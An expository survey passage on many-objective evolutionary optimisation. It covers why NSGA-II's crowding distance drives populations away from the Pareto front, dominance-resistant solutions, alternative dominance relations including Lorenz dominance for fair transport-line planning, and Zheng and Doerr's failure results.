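Someone eventually has to choose one policy, and at one minute each, reading the 6,000 grade lists in the robot's worst case would take 100 hours. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of a physician choosing a radiation treatment, who can study only a few plans in detail. They argue that the size of the set matters more here than the computing time needed to find it, because the physician's time is scarcer than the computer's.

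Plots become less useful as the number of objectives, m, grows. Allmendinger and colleagues note that scatter plots work for up to three objectives but beyond that lose information about which solutions dominate which. Plotting every pair of objectives separately takes m(m − 1)/2 charts, or 45 for ten objectives. A solution that looks poor in one chart may be on the front because of an objective that chart doesn't show.

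Some users want more than a short list. Aguirre and colleagues contrast an operations manager, who needs a schedule today and would be overwhelmed by too many alternatives, with engineers who are still working out what their design problem is. The engineers may want tens or even hundreds of thousands of solutions, which they analyse by computer to learn how the design variables affect the trade-offs and whether they have formulated the problem well.

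Stating a preference takes much less information than inspecting a front. A list of weights or targets has only one entry per objective, and comparing every pair of ten objectives takes 45 answers. But people must then judge trade-offs before they have seen what is possible. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a way to combine the two. The decision maker looks at a coarse approximation, narrows the range of interest and asks for a finer approximation there. If the robot's owner can rule out half of the range on each of the four safety objectives, only a sixteenth of the grid remains.

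## How search stalls when almost nothing is dominated

A short list of trade-offs helps the robot's owner only if the policies on it lie near the front, and a search with many objectives often fails to get that far. The trouble starts with how algorithms such as NSGA-II choose survivors. With a population of 100, NSGA-II keeps 100 of 200 candidates. In a random pool with ten independent objectives, at least 161 of the 200 would be non-dominated on average, by the bound derived earlier. Dominance would then eliminate at most 39 candidates on average, leaving at least 61 to be eliminated by crowding distance.

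With fewer objectives, the first layer takes a few rounds to reach at least 100 members. Once it does, all survivors come from it and none dominates another, so dominance can't be used to choose between parents. Purshouse and Fleming found that the non-dominated share reached 100% within the first ten rounds, whether there were 3, 6 or 12 objectives. After that, dominance improves the population only when an offspring dominates a current member, and such offspring become rarer as objectives are added.

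Most decisions now depend on the crowding distance, which combines the gaps between a candidate's two neighbours on each objective. The best and worst candidates on an objective have a neighbour on only one side, so the original algorithm gives both an infinite distance, and they survive ahead of the rest of the layer. With two objectives this is harmless, because the worst candidate on one objective in a non-dominated set is the best on the other. With three or more, the worst candidate on one objective need not be the best on any, because it stays non-dominated as long as it beats each rival on at least one objective.

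The clumsy robot from the earlier example stays in the first layer only because it obeys stop commands slightly more reliably than the others. If it breaks 50 vases a year and the other 99 robots in the layer break at most two, it is the most isolated robot on breakages, so NSGA-II keeps it and is more likely to select it as a parent. Its offspring will probably be clumsy too, and they will also be isolated until enough robots have similar breakage counts.

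### A benchmark with a known front

To test this explanation, one needs a problem in which the distance to the front is easy to measure. Purshouse and Fleming used DTLZ2, from a family of benchmarks that Deb, Thiele, Laumanns and Zitzler introduced in *Scalable test problems for evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (2001). These problems can have any number of objectives, and the exact shape and location of their fronts are known. DTLZ2 is a minimisation problem, so smaller scores are better. With three objectives, a solution consists of twelve numbers x₁ to x₁₂ between 0 and 1, and its scores are

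f₁ = (1 + g) cos(πx₁/2) cos(πx₂/2)

f₂ = (1 + g) cos(πx₁/2) sin(πx₂/2)

f₃ = (1 + g) sin(πx₁/2)

where g = (x₃ − 0.5)² + … + (x₁₂ − 0.5)²

The squares of the three scores add up to (1 + g)², so every solution lies at distance 1 + g from the origin. The front is the part of the sphere of radius 1 where no score is negative, and a solution reaches it when its ten distance variables, x₃ to x₁₂, all equal 0.5. The position variables, x₁ and x₂, determine where on the sphere the solution lies. Each further objective adds one position variable but no distance variables. A random solution has g ≈ 0.83 on average, and the worst possible value is 2.5.

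Very poor solutions can be hard to dominate here. The solution with scores (3.5, 0, 0) is as far from the front as possible, but the balanced front solution (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) doesn't dominate it, because the balanced solution is worse on the second and third objectives. There is also much more room far from the front for well-separated solutions. The outermost shell has 3.5² ≈ 12 times the area of the front with three objectives, and 3.5¹¹ times, or nearly a million, with twelve. A rule that favours isolated solutions therefore tends to favour ones far from the front.

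### NSGA-II against random tie-breaking

Purshouse and Fleming compared NSGA-II with an otherwise identical copy that chooses at random wherever NSGA-II uses the crowding distance. Both versions kept a population of 100 for 1,000 rounds. In some runs offspring came only from mutation, which randomly changes the variables of one parent, and in others only from recombination, which mixes the variables of two. For each method, the experiment covered all 144 combinations of 12 probabilities of changing a variable and 12 typical sizes of change. Each combination was run only once, so a single result means little, but a pattern across neighbouring settings is better evidence.

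In the random starting populations, about 30% of solutions were non-dominated with three objectives and about 80% with twelve. Independent objectives would give 14% and 98%. The difference makes sense because the position variables of DTLZ2 make the objectives conflict, while g raises or lowers them all together.

Purshouse and Fleming also compared offspring with their parents over the first ten rounds. As objectives were added, fewer offspring dominated a parent, and a large share neither dominated a parent nor were dominated by one, even when mutation or recombination changed relatively few variables. This is partly because of the equations. Changing only distance variables multiplies every score by the same factor, so either the parent or the child dominates the other. Changing a position variable as well usually improves some scores and worsens others. If mutation changes each variable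 with probability 0.25, it leaves all position variables unchanged in 56% of children with three objectives, but in only 4% with twelve. Raising that 4% to 56% would require lowering the probability to about 0.05.

With three objectives, both versions got close to the front under a wide range of settings. The range shrank with six objectives and again with twelve. Under mutation, it shrank much more for NSGA-II than for the copy. When mutations were frequent and large, NSGA-II with twelve objectives ended considerably further from the front than a random sample of 100 solutions would be. Under recombination, NSGA-II already moved far away from the front with six objectives. At one setting, which recombined every variable with medium-sized changes, it finished much further from the front than its starting population, while the copy got close to the front. Purshouse and Fleming never saw the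 copy move away from the front in this way.

The two versions differ only in how they break ties, so the crowding distance must cause the backward movement. Consistent with this, NSGA-II behaved like the copy when it changed variables very rarely. Most offspring were then exact duplicates of a parent, and duplicates all have a crowding distance of zero, so NSGA-II was also choosing at random.

Recombination probably made matters worse because the operator in this experiment places children further from their parents the more the parents differ. If selection favours solutions far from the front, the parents' distance variables cluster around poor values, and recombination then searches more closely around those values. The position variables remain diverse, so the population keeps spreading out in every direction.

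Breaking ties at random does not solve the problem either. Without a diversity rule, the population often collapsed onto a small part of the front, and with three objectives NSGA-II achieved a good spread under many more settings than the copy without the rule. Even with 12 objectives, some settings gave both versions well-spread solutions close to the front, but very few recombination settings did. The recombination settings from earlier studies worked for NSGA-II with three objectives but became steadily less suitable as objectives were added. An engineer who tunes an algorithm on a problem with few objectives may therefore get poor results on one with many.

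Purshouse and Fleming also tried populations of 10 and 1,000 with six objectives. The larger population helped recombination, because recombination needs varied parents to produce varied children, but under mutation the distance to the front hardly changed.

These results come from single runs on one test problem, but other work is consistent with them. Purshouse and Fleming cite an earlier comparison by Khare, Yao and Deb in which NSGA-II's solutions to many-objective problems were well spread but far from the front. Zheng and Doerr later proved that NSGA-II can fail with three or more objectives.

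### Solutions that resist dominance

The term "dominance resistance" goes back to Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi's *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs* (2001), on multi-objective evolutionary algorithms. They defined dominance-resistant solutions as those that are extremely poor on at least one objective but for which a search almost never finds a dominating solution. They credited Kita and others with noticing such solutions in 1996. Purshouse and Fleming applied the idea to offspring that neither dominate their parents nor are dominated by them, whether or not the offspring are poor on any objective.

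Ikeda and colleagues gave an example with only two variables, x and y, both between −50 and 50. The three objectives, all to be minimised, are x², (x − 20)² and y². The first two conflict when x is between 0 and 20, and the third is best at y = 0, so the optimal solutions are those with y = 0 and x between 0 and 20.

The solution x = 8, y = 40 has scores (64, 144, 1600). A much better compromise, x = 12, y = 6, has scores (144, 64, 36), but it doesn't dominate the first solution because 144 is worse than 64. A solution that dominates the first must have x exactly 8, since any other x makes one of the first two scores worse. A mutation that changes both variables by random amounts will essentially never produce such a solution. The solution x = −3, y = 10 is easy to dominate. Any x between −3 and 3 combined with any y between −10 and 10 is at least as good on all three objectives, and these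 combinations make up 1.2% of the search space.

The same argument applies to every solution with x between 0 and 20, a fifth of the search space. Ikeda and colleagues ran a simple dominance-based algorithm on this problem with a population of 100, and its solutions scattered over the whole strip, including values of y near 50 and −50. A method that ignores dominance and repeatedly removes solutions that are poor on a single objective did much better, and its population gathered near y = 0. This result does not show that dominance is a bad criterion in general, because the dominance-based algorithm had found a wider front with fewer poor solutions on a two-objective test.

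Ikeda and colleagues extended the example to any problem whose objectives fall into two groups that depend on separate variables. If a solution is Pareto-optimal for one group, any solution that dominates it must have exactly the same scores on that group. For example, separate settings might control a robot's driving and its handling of private information. Once the robot's driving is Pareto-optimal for speed and breakages, a search will hardly ever find another robot that dominates it, however much private information the first one leaks.

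### How far the crowding distance can lead

In *Effects of Dominance Resistant Solutions*, Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) found that such solutions greatly hinder search. They used DTLZ1, a relative of DTLZ2 with a flat front on which each solution's scores add up to 0.5. The sum of a solution's scores therefore indicates how far it is from the front. The worst possible sum is about 551, and random solutions average about 271. They ran NSGA-II 51 times for each number of objectives and averaged the sum over its final solutions.

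They then enlarged the region where solutions resist dominance by assigning very poor scores to any solution whose scores on all but one objective added up to less than a small number ε. This removes a thin sliver along each axis and leaves a wall parallel to that axis. Only solutions with the same scores on every objective except the one on that axis can dominate a solution on the wall.

| Objectives | Average sum of scores, original DTLZ1 | With ε = 0.001 | With ε = 0.1 |
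|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.505 | 54.3 | 95.8 |
| 5 | 0.762 | 217.6 | 233.1 |
| 8 | 170.6 | 483.6 | 486.9 |
| 10 | 432.1 | 506.2 | 508.5 |

On the original problem with ten objectives, NSGA-II's final solutions were on average much worse than random ones. This result is averaged over many runs with ordinary settings, so it fills a gap in the earlier evidence. The sliver of width 0.001 made results much worse even with three objectives, where NSGA-II had otherwise come within about 1% of the optimal sum. Ishibuchi and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of these benchmarks to dominance-resistant solutions rather than to the number of objectives. They also mention a 2008 study by Mostaghim and Schmeck in which random search outperformed NSGA-II on DTLZ2 with 10 to 20 objectives.

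A population can also reach the front and then leave it. In *Enabling Dominance Resistance in Visualisable Distance-Based Many-Objective Problems* (2016), Fieldsend built test problems whose solutions are points on a plane, so the population's position is visible. Each objective has its own set of markers on the plane, and its value is the distance to the nearest one. The optimal solutions lie inside regions whose corners include a marker for every objective. Other regions lack markers for one or more objectives, so solutions there do badly on those objectives but well on the others.

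On two of these problems, with three and four objectives, NSGA-II had converged on the optimal regions after 10,000 evaluations. After 100,000, nearly its whole population was in the regions with missing markers. Fieldsend suggests that the optimal solutions were lost because of the crowding distance, since they tend to have similar scores and so look crowded, while the poor solutions are further apart. As the search finds more poor solutions that nothing in the population dominates, they gradually replace the optimal ones. A second algorithm, which scores each solution by how much the others would have to improve to match or beat it on every objective, kept most of its population in the optimal regions, but often lost one of two separate regions altogether.

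### Weak Pareto boundaries

Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Weak Pareto Boundary*, analyse where dominance-resistant solutions come from. A solution is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other feasible solution is better on every objective. A weak Pareto boundary consists of weakly Pareto-optimal points that are not on the Pareto front, because another solution improves at least one objective without worsening any. The solution x = 8, y = 40 in the earlier example is on such a boundary because no solution improves all three of its scores, but some reduce y² without affecting the other two.

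Zheng and colleagues define a solution's degree of dominance resistance as 1 divided by the probability that a randomly sampled solution dominates it. If one sample in 1,000 would dominate a solution, its degree is 1,000. The degree is infinite on the boundary, where the probability is zero, and can be very large but still finite close to it.

The degree can grow quickly. Suppose there are five objectives, each scored from 0 (best) to 1, and every combination of scores is equally likely. The probability that a random solution dominates a given one is then the product of the given solution's five scores. A solution that scores 0.2 on everything has a degree of 1/0.2⁵, or 3,125. A solution that scores 0.01 on four objectives and 1 on the fifth has nearly the same average score, but its degree is 100 million.

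How fast the degree of resistance grows near the boundary depends on ν, the number of objectives on which a boundary point cannot improve without losing on others. With m objectives, ν ranges from 1 to m − 1. At a small distance Δ from the boundary, the probability of sampling a dominating solution is proportional to Δ^ν, so halving the distance multiplies the degree of resistance by about 2^ν. The largest possible factor is 4 with three objectives and 512 with ten.

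The result assumes uniform sampling over the possible scores, but an evolutionary algorithm creates most offspring near existing solutions. It also holds only close to the boundary. In one calculation with three objectives, solutions near a boundary with ν = 2 were harder to dominate than those near a boundary with ν = 1 up to a distance of about 0.54, and easier beyond that.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory in most cases. In 30 runs on a five-objective problem with a flat front, an algorithm with a modified dominance rule kept about 3.9 million solutions near boundaries with ν = 4 but only 435 near those with ν = 1, counting every round. By the paper's formulas, the ν = 1 boundaries are far larger on this problem, so boundary size doesn't explain the difference. In the two exceptions, both on strongly curved fronts, an algorithm that searches along preset directions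 kept more solutions near ν = 1 boundaries than near ν = 2 boundaries.

The same paper compared six recent algorithms on 16 new three-objective problems. The method that selects by the volume of objective space a set dominates was best on six, the one with the modified dominance rule on five, and two others on four and one. The modified dominance rule was the most accurate on the three connected fronts with the largest weak boundaries, but it came last on four of the five fronts with gaps. An algorithm that adapts its search directions to the shape of the front was best on four of those five, although it kept some dominance-resistant solutions. On the three connected fronts, its average error was more than seven times that of the modified dominance rule.

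Some optimal solutions look just like dominance-resistant ones. On a very strongly curved front with two objectives to be minimised, (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.05) may both be optimal. The first is slightly better on one objective and far worse on the other, so a rule strict enough to remove dominance-resistant solutions may remove it too. *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this conflict. The conflict also appeared in Zheng and colleagues' tests on a strongly curved front with separate outer pieces. The method with the modified dominance rule missed one outer piece, the method with preset directions missed two, and the volume-based method missed all of them.

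## The case for loosening Pareto dominance

Dominance-resistant solutions can survive because of a tiny advantage in one objective, so some researchers conclude that Pareto dominance is too strict. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives the example of searching for predictive models that are both accurate and small. A minimal model with a large error can stay in the population for many rounds, although no user would accept it.

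The case for loosening Pareto dominance is stronger with many objectives. Suppose robots are scored from 0 to 10 on each of ten objectives. Robot A scores 8 on nine of them and 5.0 on the tenth. Robot B scores 2 on the nine and 5.1 on the tenth. Neither robot dominates, because B leads by 0.1 on the tenth objective, even though it trails by a total of 54 points on the other nine. Nearly any owner would choose A. A search that could rank pairs like this one could again favor some candidates over others, without anyone having to supply weights.

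### Ignoring small differences

Laumanns, Thiele, Deb and Zitzler proposed ε-dominance in 2002. A ε-dominates B if, on every objective, A's score plus a small allowance ε is at least B's score. Some versions multiply A's score by 1 + ε instead, as in the approximate Pareto curves described earlier. With ε = 0.1, robot A ε-dominates robot B, and B does not ε-dominate A.

The allowance is the same however much a candidate gains in return. If B scored 5.3 on the tenth objective, A would no longer ε-dominate it with an ε of 0.1, even though B would still be 54 points behind on the rest. A robot that scores 0.1 less than A on every objective ε-dominates A, even though A dominates it in the ordinary sense. A search therefore cannot simply delete every candidate that another one ε-dominates. The usual solution is to divide objective space into boxes, compare the boxes by ordinary dominance and keep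 one candidate per box.

A modest ε also adds little selection pressure when there are many objectives. With ten objectives whose scores are independent and evenly spread, an ε of one tenth of the range raises the share of random pairs that can be ranked from 0.2% to 1.1%. *Coevolutionary Framework for Generalized Multimodal Multi-objective Optimization* (2022) reports that ε-dominance can greatly shorten the time to a good approximation but drastically slows the search when few different score lists are possible. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) reports that ε-dominance also tends to favour less extreme solutions, and mentions a later adaptive version designed to keep solutions at the edges of the front.

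### Widening the dominated region

A different approach lets gains on some objectives compensate for losses on others. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A New Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Generalized Pareto Dominance*, replace each score by an adjusted one. When larger scores are better, the adjusted score on objective i is

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + δ × (the sum of the other scores)

and A beats B if A's adjusted scores dominate B's. With δ = 0 this is Pareto dominance. With δ = 1 every adjusted score equals the plain sum, so the rule ranks all candidates by their totals. On the tenth objective, robot A has 5.0 + 72δ and robot B has 5.1 + 18δ, so A wins as soon as δ reaches 0.1/54, or about 0.0019. A very slight loosening is enough for this pair.

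Since the rule is ordinary dominance applied to different numbers, it cannot produce cycles. It also agrees with Pareto dominance whenever one solution Pareto-dominates another, so any solution that no achievable rival beats under the new rule is Pareto-optimal. However, the rule can discard a Pareto-optimal solution if gaining its last point on one objective requires giving up more than 1/δ points in total on the others.

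Wang, Deutz and colleagues (2020) describe the same idea geometrically in *Improving Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms by Means of Edge-Rotated Cones*. The region that a solution dominates is a corner with one edge per objective, and rotating the edges outwards widens it. Wang and colleagues see the loss of some front solutions as an advantage, because the wider region tends to preserve knee points, where a small gain on one objective would require a large loss on another. Their algorithm uses the wider region only when no member of the population Pareto-dominates another, and otherwise uses Pareto dominance.

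The tests covered rotations from 3° to 30°, with populations of 100 and 15 runs per setting. On DTLZ2, a benchmark with a spherical front, a 15° rotation raised NSGA-II's hypervolume (the volume of objective space that its solutions dominate) from 0.60 to 0.68 with four objectives, from 0.12 to 0.82 with six and from 0.02 to 0.89 with eight. But with four objectives, the average distance from points on the front to the nearest solution found also rose, from 0.163 to 0.187, which suggests that the search had lost part of the front. A 10° rotation improved both measures.

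At 30°, the hypervolume fell to zero with six and eight objectives because the rotation was too large. Wang and colleagues allow any rotation below 45°, but that limit is correct only for two objectives. With m objectives, the widened dominance rule reduces to comparing sums of the objectives at an angle whose sine is 1/√m, which is 30° for four objectives, 24° for six and 21° for eight. Beyond that angle, the rule can count a solution as dominated because it is better on every objective.

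Sato, Aguirre and Tanaka introduced an older method, controlling the dominance area of solutions (CDAS), in 2007. It adds to each score κ times the square root of the sum of the squares of the other scores. Robot A then has 5.0 + 24κ on the tenth objective and robot B has 5.1 + 6κ, so A wins once κ reaches about 0.0056. Because of the squares, a one-point gain counts for more on an objective where the score is already high, and the result depends on where the designer puts zero.

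*Many Objective Particle Swarm Optimisation* (Woolard, 2014) tested CDAS with up to 30 objectives in a particle swarm, a method in which candidates move towards good solutions that they or others have found. CDAS worked exceptionally well for deciding which of those solutions to keep. When only closeness to the front mattered, however, an ordinary single-objective swarm that optimised a plain sum of the objectives did best. This most extreme form of loosening approached the front fastest but sacrificed spread along it.

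Zhu and colleagues try to recover the spread by running m versions of their rule side by side, each leaving a different objective unadjusted. Robot B loses to A in nine of the ten versions but survives in the one that leaves the tenth objective unadjusted. Zhu and colleagues report that the resulting algorithm outperformed its competitors on three real-world problems.

### Counting the objectives won

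Other relations count wins and ignore the size of differences. The simplest is the favour relation, which prefers whichever candidate is better on more objectives. Robot A wins nine to one under this relation. But the relation can form cycles, as majority votes can. Among the score lists (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each on two of the three objectives.

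When the favour relation produces a cycle, all the candidates in it get the same rank. Corne and Knowles found that in random populations of 50 with 5 to 20 objectives, this frequently put most or all candidates in one rank, leaving little basis for selecting among them.

Di Pierro's k-optimality measures how many objectives one can ignore before a candidate becomes dominated. A candidate's order is the smallest number z for which it is non-dominated on every choice of z objectives. Suppose robot A beats robot B on the first nine of ten objectives and loses on the tenth. A is dominated on the tenth objective alone but non-dominated on any two objectives, so its order is 2. B is dominated on the first nine, so its order is 10. The method ranks only candidates that are already non-dominated, and checking every subset becomes impractical beyond about 20 objectives.

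Average rank sorts the population on each objective separately and adds up each candidate's positions, so a lower total is better. In a population of two, if robot A ranks first on nine objectives and second on the tenth, it gets 9 × 1 + 2 = 11, and robot B gets 9 × 2 + 1 = 19. This method cannot produce cycles, and a dominating candidate always gets a better total than the one it dominates. However, the order of two candidates depends on the rest of the population. Adding nine poor robots that score 1 on the first nine objectives and 5.05 on the tenth moves A down to eleventh place on the tenth objective. A's total rises to 20 while B's stays at 19, so B now ranks higher.

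| Relation | Robots A and B | Can it form cycles? | Does a Pareto-dominating candidate always rank higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-dominance | A wins if ε ≥ 0.1 | Yes | No, each may ε-dominate the other |
| Generalised Pareto dominance | A wins if δ ≥ 0.0019 | No | Yes |
| CDAS | A wins if κ ≥ 0.0056 | No | Yes, if scores are non-negative |
| Favour | A wins 9 to 1 | Yes | Yes in pairs, but not always after cycles are merged |
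| k-optimality | A has order 2, B has order 10 | No | Ranks only non-dominated candidates |
| Average rank | A has 11, B has 19 | No | Yes |

Corne and Knowles compared these counting methods with random selection and with a plain sum of rescaled scores. On travelling-salesperson problems with 5 to 20 objectives and five levels of conflict, average rank beat every other method in 19 of 20 settings. Random selection beat it in the remaining setting, which had 20 strongly conflicting objectives. The favour relation was better than random selection with five objectives but worse with ten.

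In Corne and Knowles's tests, the plain sum did worse than random selection in every setting with five or ten objectives, though it had succeeded in Woolard's. The two studies used different measures. Corne and Knowles counted how much of one method's final set the other method's set matched or dominated, and a set concentrated in the middle of the front matches little of a widely spread one.

Counting can let many small gains outweigh one large loss, a weakness that mirrors the original complaint about dominance. Suppose robot C scores 8.1 on nine objectives and 0 on the tenth, while robot D scores 8.0 on the nine and 10 on the tenth. All three counting methods rank C above D when comparing only these two. If the tenth objective is stopping when told, they rank a robot that never stops above one that always does, for a gain of 0.1 on each of the other nine objectives. Generalised Pareto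 dominance ranks D above C once δ reaches about 0.011.

### Lorenz dominance

When the objectives are benefits to different groups of people, another reason to rank policies that Pareto dominance leaves unranked is that one may share the benefits more evenly. Lorenz dominance, which economists use to compare income distributions, expresses this idea. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if the running totals of its scores, added from lowest to highest, Pareto-dominate the other's.

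Michailidis and colleagues compare two policies that give two groups (8, 0) and (5, 3). Adding each policy's values from the smallest up gives running totals of (0, 8) and (3, 8), so the second policy Lorenz-dominates the first. Moving three points from the better-off group to the worse-off one, which economists call a Pigou-Dalton transfer, keeps the total at 8 and makes the distribution more equal. Every such transfer is an improvement under Lorenz dominance. A solution that Pareto-dominates another also Lorenz-dominates it, and Lorenz dominance has no cycles, so the solutions it keeps are a subset of the Pareto front. The running totals for robot A are 5, 13, 21 and so on up to 77, and those for robot B are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 23.1, so A Lorenz-dominates B.

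An unequal policy can still avoid being Lorenz-dominated if its total is large enough. For example, (3, 4) does not Lorenz-dominate (8, 0), because their running totals, starting from the smallest value, are (3, 7) and (0, 8), and 7 is less than 8.

Michailidis and colleagues introduce λ-Lorenz dominance, which lets a designer choose how strict to be by setting λ between 0 and 1. It compares λ times the sorted scores plus (1 − λ) times their running totals. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted scores, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because its sorted form, (2, 4), dominates (1, 3).

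Their main theorem states that the Lorenz front lies inside the λ-Lorenz front, which never shrinks as λ rises and always lies inside the Pareto front. To see why, let Sₖ be one policy's lead over another in the total of the k lowest scores, with S₀ = 0. λ-Lorenz dominance then requires Sₖ ≥ λSₖ₋₁ for every k, with at least one strict inequality. All the leads must therefore be non-negative, and a larger λ makes the requirement harder to meet. For (6, 4) against (8, 0), the leads are 4 and 2, so (6, 4) eliminates (8, 0) for λ up to 0.5, and both survive above that.

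### Learning fair transport lines

Michailidis and colleagues built this relation into a reinforcement learning method, the Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN). It adapts the Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), a single neural network that takes as input the current situation, a desired return vector and the number of steps in which to reach it. The network learns by imitating stored episodes. To find better episodes, the method takes a good return vector from its store, raises it by a random amount and uses the result as the network's new desired return. PCN keeps episodes close to the Pareto front of its store and penalises crowded ones, whereas LCN measures closeness to the Lorenz front.

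Two variants replace the nearest point on the Lorenz front with a single target. LCN-Redist takes the stored episode with the largest total and divides that total equally among the objectives. LCN-Mean uses the average of the Lorenz front. Both reduce the influence of unequal survivors such as (8, 0).

The main test was planning a public transport line through a city divided into a grid. The program moves from cell to cell, and each objective is the share of one group's travel demand that the line serves. The researchers formed 2 to 10 groups by average house price. Xi'an had 841 cells and lines of up to 20 steps, while Amsterdam had 1,645 cells and lines of up to 10 steps. Each method trained for at most 30,000 steps, in five runs. Besides hypervolume, the researchers measured Sen welfare, which is the total benefit multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of inequality. The table gives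 rescaled results for Xi'an.

| Objectives | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The Sen welfare results are unsurprising, because LCN searches for equal distributions and the measure scores them higher. Hypervolume doesn't measure equality, so LCN's lead there from five objectives on is better evidence that the stricter relation helped the search itself. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this lead to the size of the sets. PCN's final set grew from fewer than 10 policies with up to three objectives to more than 60 with ten, which made imitation harder, while LCN's stayed below 10.

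In Amsterdam with ten objectives, Sen welfare was 0.22 for PCN, 0.62 for LCN and 0.82 for LCN-Mean. With four to seven objectives, LCN-Redist did slightly worse than PCN in Amsterdam. A third method, GPI-LS, which trains for different weighted sums, scored far lower in Xi'an. It had much less training than in its original tests, and it ran too slowly for the researchers to try it with more than six objectives.

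In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) go further and turn fairness into a single number. Their generalised Gini function also sorts the scores, but then adds them up with fixed weights, the largest on the lowest score. One policy Lorenz-dominates another exactly when every such set of weights favours it. When neither policy Lorenz-dominates the other, their ranking depends on the weights chosen. For example, (3, 4) beats (8, 0) if the lower score has a weight above 4/7.

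Siddique and colleagues also argue that the convex coverage set always contains an optimal policy for this function. As with other non-linear preferences, that holds only if the designer allows random mixtures of policies. For the brisk, balanced and careful robots introduced at the start, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give scores of 3.6, 5 and 3.6. The balanced robot is the best of the three, but no weighted sum would pick it.

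### The preferences behind each relation

Pareto dominance needs no parameter from the user and is neutral about how much each objective matters, but every looser relation gives up some of that neutrality. An ε sets which differences are negligible, and a δ sets an exchange rate between objectives. Both depend on units, so measuring breakages per decade instead of per year can change which robot wins. Counting methods avoid this dependence by ignoring the size of each difference, but they treat all objectives as equally important.

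Lorenz dominance makes the strongest assumption, because it sorts the scores and so discards which objective produced each one. This is defensible when the objectives are the benefits to different groups of citizens. Siddique and colleagues list impartiality among their axioms of fairness, and a city may well hold that swapping two groups' benefits makes a plan neither better nor worse. Breakages and leaks of private information are not interchangeable in this way. A robot that scores 9 on avoiding breakages and 4 on protecting privacy Lorenz-dominates one that scores 3 and 9, but an owner who cares mainly about privacy would want the second.

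Defenders of these relations reply that the designer can tune the parameter. Tuning does not answer the objection for Lorenz dominance, because the first robot eliminates the second at every λ, including 1. The parameter λ controls how much inequality to accept, but the objectives remain interchangeable whatever its value.

The reply works better for widened dominance, where mild settings already rank the most lopsided pairs. A designer can also set different exchange rates for different objectives. Ikeda and colleagues proposed such a rule, α-dominance, in their 2001 paper on dominance-resistant solutions. It has a separate rate for each ordered pair of objectives, so ten objectives need 90 rates. Setting nine of them to zero ensures that no gain elsewhere can make up for a worse score on stopping when told. But a robot can then avoid elimination by being slightly better at stopping, and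 a designer who protects all ten objectives this way returns to Pareto dominance.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning is hard and that too much selection pressure can drive a population into a small part of the front. Wang and colleagues suggest returning to Pareto dominance in the final stage so that the search can accept the excluded solutions again, though it would still have to find them from a population that has gathered elsewhere.

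## The case for keeping dominance and repairing the diversity rule

The methods in the last section change dominance, the first of NSGA-II's two criteria. Other methods keep dominance and change the second criterion, the diversity rule. If a search keeps choosing badly among non-dominated candidates, the cause may be the rule that breaks ties between them. Purshouse and Fleming's experiment supports this explanation, since the population moved away from the front only when the crowding distance broke the ties. Repairing the diversity rule could also avoid the exchange rates and other preferences that come with a looser form of dominance.

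### How the crowding distance misjudges isolation

To compute crowding distances, NSGA-II sorts a layer of candidates on each objective in turn. For a given candidate and objective i, let aᵢ be the score of the next candidate up the list, bᵢ the score of the next one down, and Rᵢ the difference between the best and worst scores in the layer. The candidate's crowding distance is

(a₁ − b₁)/R₁ + (a₂ − b₂)/R₂ + … + (aₘ − bₘ)/Rₘ

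or infinity if the candidate is first or last in any list.

This works well with two objectives. Among non-dominated candidates with distinct scores, a candidate that is better on one objective must be worse on the other, so sorting by one objective gives the reverse of sorting by the other. Each candidate therefore has the same two neighbours in both lists. With three or more objectives, the lists can be in unrelated orders, and a candidate's neighbours in one list may be very far from it on the other objectives.

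Zheng and Doerr give an example with four objectives, each scored from 0 to 200, and five candidates. Two of them, (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200), are nearly identical, and so are (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99). The fifth is (100, 100, 100, 100). Summed across the four objectives, the members of each pair differ by 4 points, while the fifth candidate differs from each of the others by 202.

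On the first objective, however, the scores are 101, 100, 99, 0 and 0. The fifth candidate's neighbours are at 101 and 99, so the gap is 2 out of a range of 101. The gap is the same on the other three objectives, so the candidate's crowding distance is 8/101, or about 0.08. Each of the other four has a crowding distance of at least 3.9. If NSGA-II has to remove one candidate, it removes the only balanced one and keeps both pairs of near-duplicates.

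### Failure on a problem where every solution is optimal

Zheng and Doerr also proved that the crowding distance can make NSGA-II fail on OneMinMax, a very easy benchmark on strings of n bits. In its two-objective form, a string's scores are its number of zeros and its number of ones. A string can gain a one only by losing a zero, so no string dominates another and all are Pareto optimal. The version with a larger even number m of objectives divides the string into m/2 equal blocks and counts the zeros and ones in each. Each block has 2n/m bits, so the front has M = (2n/m + 1)^(m/2) points. In both versions, a search starts on the front and only has to spread along it.

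The theorem covers any fixed even number of objectives of four or more and any population size up to a constant multiple of M. With probability at least 1 − T·e^(−cM), where c is a positive constant, the population misses at least a fixed fraction of the front in all of the first T rounds. The expected time to find the whole front is therefore exponential in M. Zheng and Doerr prove the same for a three-objective version, which counts the zeros in the whole string and the ones in each half.

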